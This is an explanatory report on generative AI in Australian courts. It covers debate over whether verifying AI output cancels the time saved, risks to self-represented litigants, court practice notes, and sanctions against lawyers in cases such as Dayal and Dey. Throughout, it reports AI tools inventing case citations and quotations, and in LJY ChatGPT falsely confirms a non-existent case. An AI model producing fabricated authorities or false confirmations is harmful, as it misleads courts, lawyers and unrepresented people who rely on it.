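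AI companies advertise the time their tools save, but verifying the output can take as long as the time saved. Yuvaraj argues that verification takes more work because a model's output has no reliable connection to reality and a lawyer cannot see how the model arrived at it. A fluent answer is therefore no good reason to skip the check. Lawyers' duties to be honest and not to mislead the court require the check, and a person has to do it. As lawyers hand more work to AI, they have more to check. Yuvaraj adds, in The Lawyer Mag's *Lawyers should weigh possible reputational cost of AI use*, that greater trust in AI also makes mistakes more harmful to clients.

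The duties require a check, but how long it takes depends on the task. Comparing a summary with a two-page letter takes minutes, while confirming that a submission states the law correctly may take a day. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, where verification takes little effort, from core legal work, where it takes a lot. Yuvaraj's conclusion that the net value is "often negligible" therefore depends partly on how long checking takes, which an argument from duties alone cannot establish.

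*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique published on the Canadian legal site Slaw in November 2025, replies that verification has always been the lawyer's job. The critic says lawyers already check juniors' memos, expert reports and partners' drafts, and that AI changes when the checking happens. The critic thinks refining an AI draft of perhaps 60 per cent quality is faster than writing from nothing, even after time spent on verification. The critic also says that many litigators already cite cases they have not read, and faults Yuvaraj for having no measurements of time.

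The critic is right that a lawyer has to read any case before citing it, so the time spent reading should not count against AI. The extra work should count, such as searching for cases that do not exist, correcting the tool's account of real ones and finding authorities it left out. A reader with more than three decades in practice comments below the critique that it can take quite a while to establish that a made-up case does not exist, a problem that textbooks do not create. The critic says little more than Yuvaraj about how much extra work there is. The critique mentions a study of firms using these tools but gives no timings.

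The critic also objects that Yuvaraj judges GenAI largely by general-purpose chatbots, which no lawyer should use for legal research. But the Victorian census found that lawyers used public AI tools more often than specialised legal ones, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks 2026) cites a 2026 industry report in which most legal professionals used general-purpose tools at work. Specialised products can fail too, as *Dayal* had already shown. Social Science Space lists the AI tools of the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis among those involved in recorded incidents up to December 2025.

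Alimardani, Legg's co-author, is closer to Yuvaraj on this point than one might expect. After spending hours with the student assignments, he suggested that using GenAI and then checking everything may take longer than traditional research for certain tasks. The Centre says GenAI can help with many "lower level tasks" and advises lawyers to restrict it to lower-risk work. The disagreement is therefore fairly narrow and mostly concerns legal research and drafting for court.

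Researchers could test this by giving practising lawyers the same research questions, some with a current AI tool and some without. Every participant would have to confirm that each authority exists, remains good law and supports the point. The researchers would record the total time, including checking. Graders who did not know who had used AI would count the false, misdescribed and missing authorities. The results should be reported separately for each type of task, because an average could hide a large gain in summarising and a loss in research.

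Nobody appears to have published such a test of the legal research tools of 2026. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which language models helped law students draft documents faster, but that does not show how long practising lawyers need to research and verify a submission. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent for specialised legal research systems, but these figures measure errors rather than time, and they come from a 2025 article, so they describe older products.

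Better tools should reduce the time it takes to find fake cases, which supports the critic's argument. They will not reduce the reading if the lawyer must still open every judgment. They might also make drift worse, since a lawyer who has just found fifty correct citations in a row will be tempted to skip the next one.

Yuvaraj also makes an argument that does not depend on time. In a talk described in Monash University's *CLARS Visiting Scholar Seminar*, he argued that administering the law is an exercise of "cognitive relationality", roughly people reasoning with one another, and that automation cannot replace this however far it advances.

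### People who use AI in place of a lawyer

Yuvaraj's subtraction looks different for someone who cannot afford a lawyer, because the alternative may be no legal help at all. Legg discusses these litigants in his September 2025 article for The Conversation, *More people are using AI in court, not a lawyer*. By then the Centre's researchers had found 84 Australian cases, 66 of them involving self-represented litigants. Legg treats the temptation to use AI as understandable. He notes that 79 per cent of litigants in migration matters at the Federal Circuit Court had no lawyer in 2023–24. The high share of self-represented people in the dataset may therefore partly reflect how common they are in the lower courts.

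Legg mainly warns that a person with a valid claim could lose it and have to pay the opponent's legal costs, because a court must reject evidence or argument that is not real. He argues that a lawyer's client is better protected, because filing fake cases is likely to amount to negligence and the client might be able to sue, whereas a person who makes the same error without a lawyer has nobody to sue. The contrast is sound in principle, but the client would still have to show that the fake cases caused a loss. Mata would have struggled to do so, since his claim was already out of time.

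AI can also harm a litigant without inventing any cases. In *Deysel v Electra Lift Co*, decided in August 2025, a man consulted ChatGPT about the end of his employment. Its output included several suggested legal actions and a claim that his former employer had breached various obligations. It also included a recommendation to see a lawyer or union representative, which he did not do. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, found no basis for the advice, called the proceedings "hopeless" and refused to extend the deadline he had missed.

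Lawyers' conduct rules bind members of the profession, so they do not apply to self-represented litigants, who have no clients to serve competently, no junior solicitors to supervise and no practising certificate for a regulator to restrict. But the Centre, citing Bell's judgment in *May v Costaras*, says these litigants still have a duty not to mislead the court, and they must follow its practice notes. Judges usually disregard or strike out the affected material and explain the rules, since most of this misuse appears inadvertent. In *Bottrill v Graham (No 2)*, Judge Gibson said that the approach courts take to lawyers may not be appropriate for a litigant in person. Persistent or vexatious conduct can still lead to costs orders, and serious cases may amount to contempt of court.

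Verification is also harder for someone without legal training. In *LJY v Occupational Therapy Board of Australia*, a Queensland tribunal member entered the name of a non-existent case into ChatGPT, which gave false places to find the case and a detailed but false account of a suspended solicitor's appeal. A litigant who tried the same check would probably have felt reassured. Many may not check at all. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who sought legal advice from AI, found that most acted on it without reporting any verification, though some may have checked without mentioning it.

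Legg's "safest advice" to people without a lawyer is to avoid AI for legal research. He directs them instead to AustLII and Jade, free databases of Australian law, and to court and university libraries. He says those who use AI anyway should look up every case and check that the AI summarised it accurately. The Centre's report, published two months later, is slightly more permissive, accepting AI for plain-English explanations and for outlining a draft. Bell thought GenAI might improve access to justice, but Legg does not think it is well suited to that problem, "at least, not yet". A free database, however, is of limited use to someone who cannot interpret a judgment. Legg concedes that research and drafting are hard, and argues that a fair justice system needs affordable lawyers to do them.

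## Sanctions, court rules or training: the remedies Legg weighs

Legg and colleagues examine four remedies for the misuse of GenAI in litigation: education, certification, sanctions and prohibition. Their abstract does not rank them, and courts and regulators can combine them. Which remedy helps depends partly on why the lawyer made the mistake. Training can correct ignorance, but a lawyer whose checking has lapsed through verification drift may respond better to a form with a question about the check, or to the threat of a penalty.

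### Education and the 2024 proposals

In The Conversation in March 2024, Legg and McNamara accepted that guidance helps but said "a mandatory approach is needed". They wanted Australian courts to adopt practice notes or rules on using GenAI in litigation. They also wanted technology competence to become, "at the very least", a requirement of lawyers' continuing education. At the time, the barristers' association in New South Wales had issued a guide for its members, and two law societies had published articles on responsible use.

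Most of the larger courts have since issued rules or guidelines. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list current to 9 June 2026, includes documents from the federal courts and courts in all five mainland states, and a joint statement by legal regulators in New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia. Courts overseas were writing rules at the same time, so the 2024 article may have had little to do with the Australian ones.

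Compulsory training had made less progress by late 2025. That September, the Victorian regulator advised lawyers who intend to use AI to "consider" professional development. Two months later the Centre was still recommending technology competency requirements, although in explaining them it mentioned only encouraging lawyers to keep learning. The Victorian Law Reform Commission lists some voluntary courses, a 2023 program on ChatGPT by the Judicial College of Victoria and a digital literacy webinar for lawyers and judges.

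The best argument for compulsory training is that many lawyers don't read voluntary guidance. Fewer than a third of the lawyers in the 2025 Victorian census had read the guidelines of the state's two main trial courts. But several of Alimardani's students misreported their sources even after training, so an annual seminar is unlikely to be enough. The Centre wants law schools to teach research and writing both with and without AI, and to build verification habits from the start of the degree. That seems more promising than a single warning about hallucination, though nobody has shown that it reduces errors.

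### Certification

Certification requires the person filing a document to state that they have checked it. In New South Wales, the author of submissions prepared with GenAI must verify in the submissions that every citation exists and is accurate and relevant (Williams, Roe and colleagues, 2026, *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?*). This requirement reminds the author to check just before filing. It should also make discipline easier, because a lawyer who signs a false statement cannot plausibly claim that nobody warned them of the risk.

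However, a signature does not guarantee that the signer has checked the citations. LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata* under penalty of perjury without looking up a single case. In *Bottrill*, the New South Wales case, the court had already adopted the verification rule, but the self-represented defendant left out the required statement and cited cases and court rules that were partly imaginary.

Disclosing the use of AI warns a court about a document but does not certify that the document is accurate. In *Wang v Moutidis*, decided in Victoria in August 2025, a self-represented defendant told the court that AI had written his closing submissions. The submissions contained invented cases and invented quotations from expert reports. The judge set them aside and relied on what the defendant had said in court.

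The Centre recommends standard wording for disclosure, and a verification statement or checkbox on court forms. A checkbox takes almost no effort, but people can tick it without thinking. Victoria's current rule requires no statement in advance, but it is more demanding in one respect, because people must be prepared to identify the passages that AI produced and explain how they verified them. A lawyer can do that reliably only by keeping a record. Courts could combine the two approaches by using the checkbox routinely and occasionally asking to see the lawyer's record.

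### What New South Wales prohibits

The Supreme Court of New South Wales went further than certification in Practice Note SC Gen 23, which Chief Justice Bell issued in November 2024. Its *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024) records that the court first reviewed other jurisdictions' rules and consulted the state's bar association and law society. The court made minor clarifications in January 2025, before the note took effect on 3 February (Supreme Court of New South Wales, 2025).

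The note forbids the use of GenAI to generate affidavits, witness statements, character references and other evidence. The first three must also state that GenAI was not used to generate them. Expert witnesses need the court's permission to use GenAI in a report. They must then identify the parts it helped prepare, name the program and version, and attach records that include the prompts. The note also restricts what people may enter into an AI tool. For example, they may enter material obtained by subpoena only into a controlled system where it stays confidential, is used only for that case, and is not used to train the provider's models.

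These prohibitions do not cover legal submissions, which a lawyer in New South Wales may draft with GenAI and file after verifying the citations. The state therefore deals with fabricated citations mainly through certification and uses prohibition to protect evidence.

Bell's reasons fit that division fairly well. Mondaq's *NSW Supreme Court's new rules for AI in legal practice* gives embellishing or diluting a witness's evidence as an example of what the ban should prevent. Such changes can't be looked up the way a fabricated case can, because there is no record of what the witness would have said without a chatbot's help. According to Neilson (2024), in *‘Not a substitute’*, Bell also wanted to keep inaccuracies and "laziness" out of the profession. He applied the ban to closed AI systems as well as public ones, so privacy was not his only concern.

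The Chief Justice has acknowledged that his court is more cautious than other jurisdictions. Lawyers Weekly's *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive Gen AI rule* quotes him as "unapologetic" about this, though he accepted that better technology might address some of his concerns. In *Book Review*, published in the same journal issue as the article by Legg and colleagues, Bell (2025) wrote that regulators need to understand GenAI's possibilities and limitations to strike "an appropriate balance".

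An early commentary published by Mondaq (2024) warned that such a prescriptive note could leave gaps and discourage innovations that make litigation more efficient. The note is also hard to enforce, because a judge usually cannot tell whether a chatbot reworded an affidavit. Williams and colleagues report that the note's definition of GenAI excludes dedicated legal research software, which a lawyer might wrongly take to mean that such tools are safe, despite *Dayal*.

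In their 2024 proposal, Legg and McNamara assumed that lawyers would keep using GenAI. They wanted clear requirements that would "encourage appropriate adoption", and they mentioned outright bans only as one way US courts had responded. The Centre describes the New South Wales rules as "proscriptive in several respects" but does not call for their repeal.

In November 2025, Bell opened a review of the Supreme Court's note and invited submissions from the profession by 18 December (Bell, 2025, *Statement regarding use of Gen AI*). The Centre says he mentioned its report in the announcement. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2026) adopted the same rules on 12 January, along with any future amendments. The Centre still listed the Supreme Court's note as under review in June 2026, and Williams and colleagues still presented its restrictions as current in September.

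### Victoria, the Federal Court and the case for common rules

Victoria took a more permissive approach. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) published a practice note on 14 May, after the Victorian Law Reform Commission's review. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*, the note allows AI tools and acknowledges that they may improve access to justice, but provides for sanctions against lawyers who cite unverified output. It applies to AI generally, while the New South Wales note applies only to GenAI. It also covers everyone who appears before the court or files documents there, including witnesses.

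The Federal Court's practice note falls between the two. Anyone who uses GenAI to prepare an affidavit, expert report or other evidence must disclose this at the start of the document and say where and how they used it. For other documents, they generally need to disclose it only if the court directs them to. Witnesses' statements must still reflect their own recollection and knowledge.

A lawyer who drafts part of an affidavit with GenAI therefore faces a different rule in each of the three courts. The New South Wales practice note prohibits this. The Federal Court requires the lawyer to disclose it at the top of the document. In Victoria, the lawyer may have to identify the passage and explain how it was checked if the court asks. Queensland's practice direction is narrower and applies only to the person responsible for submissions.

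In November 2025, the Centre recommended that courts harmonise their approaches, and that regulators align practice standards and map them clearly to lawyers' ethical duties. Lawyers who have to look up a different rule for each court are more likely to get one wrong. The argument for waiting is that nobody knows yet which model works best, and a uniform rule adopted too early could spread a mistake across the country. Courts could standardise the wording of disclosure statements now, before settling whether AI may help with an affidavit.

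### *Dayal* and the regulator's restrictions

The sanctions cases begin with *Dayal*, named after the pseudonym a court gave to a Victorian solicitor. barnoldlaw's blog post *No, Just No* (2024) reproduces long extracts from the two judgments. On 19 July 2024 the solicitor appeared for a husband in the Federal Circuit and Family Court, as agent for another firm. Judge Humphreys asked both sides for any authorities she could read during a break, and the solicitor handed up a one-page list of four cases. Neither she nor her staff could find them, and he did not provide copies when her staff asked.

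When the hearing resumed, the judge asked the solicitor whether he had used AI. He replied that the list came from LEAP, a legal practice management package, and that LEAP has an AI feature. The judge arranged for the husband to consult another lawyer about whether to keep the solicitor, and the husband decided to keep him. She adjourned the hearing and gave the solicitor a month to respond to a proposed regulatory referral.

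The lawyer admitted that nobody had checked the list. He apologised unconditionally, paid the other side's costs for the wasted hearing, informed his professional insurer and asked the judge not to refer him. The judge's court had no AI guidelines at the time, so she drew on guidelines from two Victorian courts, reasoning that these reflected duties every lawyer already has.

On 27 August Humphreys referred him anyway. She said she was not trying to punish him, and that the public interest required the regulator to know about such conduct as more lawyers used AI. She withheld his name and his firm's. According to Hearsay, she left the regulator to decide whether to investigate further.

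Almost a year later, on 19 August 2025, the regulator restricted the solicitor's practice. According to the Victorian Legal Services Board's *Statement on the ‘Mr Dayal’ matter* (2025), he may no longer run his own firm, practise as a principal or handle money held in trust for clients. He may work only as an employee and must be supervised for two years, during which he and his supervisor must report quarterly. Doraisamy (2025), in *Should students face sanctions for AI use (like lawyers are)?*, called him the first Australian practitioner to face professional sanctions for using AI in court.

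The referral led to restrictions that probably cost him far more than the hearing he had already paid for, though it was not meant as punishment. The Centre concludes from the case that remedial steps may reduce the consequences without preventing a referral. The same court's appeal bench cited the decision favourably in *Mertz & Mertz (No 3)* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

### *Valu (No 2)* and the 2026 migration case

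Judge Skaros made a similar referral in *Valu (No 2)* on 31 January 2025. The solicitor had used ChatGPT to prepare an application and submissions in a migration case, and the documents included quotations from a tribunal decision that did not exist. The government's side spotted the problem. Hearsay's *Senior Practitioner Referred to Regulator for Incorporating Fake AI Generated Decisions* records that the solicitor's counsel said in mitigation that his client was at the end of his career.

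Judge Skaros accepted that the lawyer was deeply embarrassed and would not repeat the conduct. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Experienced lawyer referred to regulator over ChatGPT blunder*, the judge also accepted that the lawyer had not deliberately left the other side out of his email to the court. But Skaros saw a "strong public interest" in telling the New South Wales regulator, given lawyers' increasing use of GenAI, and referred the lawyer without publishing his name.

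Humphreys and Skaros both justified their referrals partly by a trend in the profession. That is a rather weak reason for referring an individual lawyer, since a court could tell a regulator about a trend without putting an apologetic lawyer's practising certificate at risk. A better reason is that only the regulator can investigate the rest of a lawyer's practice and decide whether clients need protection.

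By September 2026 the court was prepared to use publicity as a sanction. In *Dey v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship (No 2)*, a migration applicant's submissions had cited six hallucinated authorities, and the government sought costs, including from the applicant's lawyer personally. On 1 March 2026 the lawyer filed a submission opposing a personal costs order that cited five more authorities that did not exist. He withdrew it on 5 May. Carolino (2026), in *FCFCOA sanctions lawyer for improper genAI use in migration case*, reports that the court itself discovered the use of GenAI, and that the lawyer admitted the false citations after the court asked for clarification.

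Neilson (2026), in *$9k penalty for lawyer’s ‘unacceptable’ use of AI*, reports that Gurdial Singh Ranji Singh, the principal of a migration law firm, asked the court to limit his personal liability to A$1,500. The court ordered him to pay A$9,600 and his client to pay A$6,700. It accepted that his remorse was genuine and thought he was unlikely to repeat the conduct, but still named him in its reasons and orders as a public reprimand. The costs order was only partly about AI. Singh had also missed two hearings on costs, and Judge Simone Bingham criticised both his absence and the use of court resources to check his work.

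### Who faced a referral, who paid and whom the courts named

*Dayal*, *Valu (No 2)*, *JNE24* and *Dey* all came from the same federal court. *Solicitor, 2 counsel referred to regulator for AI use* (Neilson, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the court also referred a South Australian solicitor and two Victorian barristers to their regulators and ordered the solicitor, whom it called Ms G, to pay A$10,000. Barry Nilsson's *AI in the courtroom* describes what appears to be the same case. The solicitor blamed a paralegal who had used AI without her knowledge, but the court rejected the excuse.

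| Case | Regulatory referral | Payment by the lawyer or firm | Did the court publish the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dayal*, August 2024 | Yes | Voluntary payment for the wasted hearing | No |
| *Valu (No 2)*, January 2025 | Yes | None in the Centre's summary | No |
| *Murray*, July 2025 | No | Firm paid indemnity costs | Firm and principal yes, junior no |
| *JNE24*, August 2025 | Yes | A$8,371.30 | No |
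| Ms G and two barristers, December 2025 | Yes, all three | Ms G, A$10,000 | Ms G no |
| *Dey (No 2)*, September 2026 | None in Carolino's account | A$9,600 | Yes, as a reprimand |

In these cases the courts tended to withhold names when they made a referral. In *Murray* and *Dey*, the courts instead used publicity as part of their own response. The costs orders mainly compensate the other side, though they look like fines, so their size depends largely on how much work the false citations caused. A lawyer whose opponent spots the problem quickly may pay little for the same conduct.

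### Do anonymous referrals deter other lawyers?

Anonymity removes some of the embarrassment that might make other lawyers careful. For almost a year, anyone who read *Dayal* saw an apology, a voluntary payment and a referral with no known result. The judgment in *JNE24* came four days before the regulator restricted Dayal's practice, so the restrictions could not have influenced the lawyer in that case. Singh filed his costs submission six months after the regulator announced the restrictions. His case shows that the warning did not reach or persuade everyone, but lawyers who took notice and checked their citations do not appear in court records.

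Publicly naming lawyers has not solved the problem either. The lawyers in *Mata* received a US$5,000 penalty and worldwide publicity. Less than a year later, Legg and McNamara observed that fake cases kept appearing "despite adverse publicity". A lawyer who believes a citation is genuine does not expect a penalty for using it. Costs orders against firms, as in *Murray*, may work better because they give other firms a reason to set up checks in advance. The Centre's advice on supervision includes encouraging staff to speak openly about their use of AI. If a paralegal hides using a chatbot, the supervising partner won't know to check for the mistakes that can result.

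Anonymity also has a benefit if it makes lawyers more willing to admit a mistake early, though none of these cases shows whether it does. The case for naming a lawyer is stronger when the lawyer repeats the conduct, as Singh did within the same proceeding.

The Centre calls Australian judges' approach to GenAI "measured and pragmatic" and says they respond to inadvertent misuse with education and proportionate case management, and more firmly to serious or repeated breaches. *Dey*, decided ten months after the Centre's report, fits that description. *Dayal* fits less well, since a single unchecked list led to two years of supervision, while the lawyers in *GR* filed false material twice and were only criticised. However, the regulator, not the judge, chose the restrictions in *Dayal*, and it may have known more about the solicitor's practice than appears in the judgment. Neither Legg and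 McNamara's 2024 article nor the Centre's recommendations propose a particular penalty.

The Centre recommends that regulators share anonymised lessons from misconduct investigations involving AI. That could preserve much of a referral's deterrent effect without identifying the lawyer. The Victorian statement on *Dayal* gives other lawyers some guidance by listing the restrictions, but it gives no reasons for the two years of supervision or the ban on handling trust money. They would learn more from an account of which checks he had skipped and what he could have done to keep his practice.
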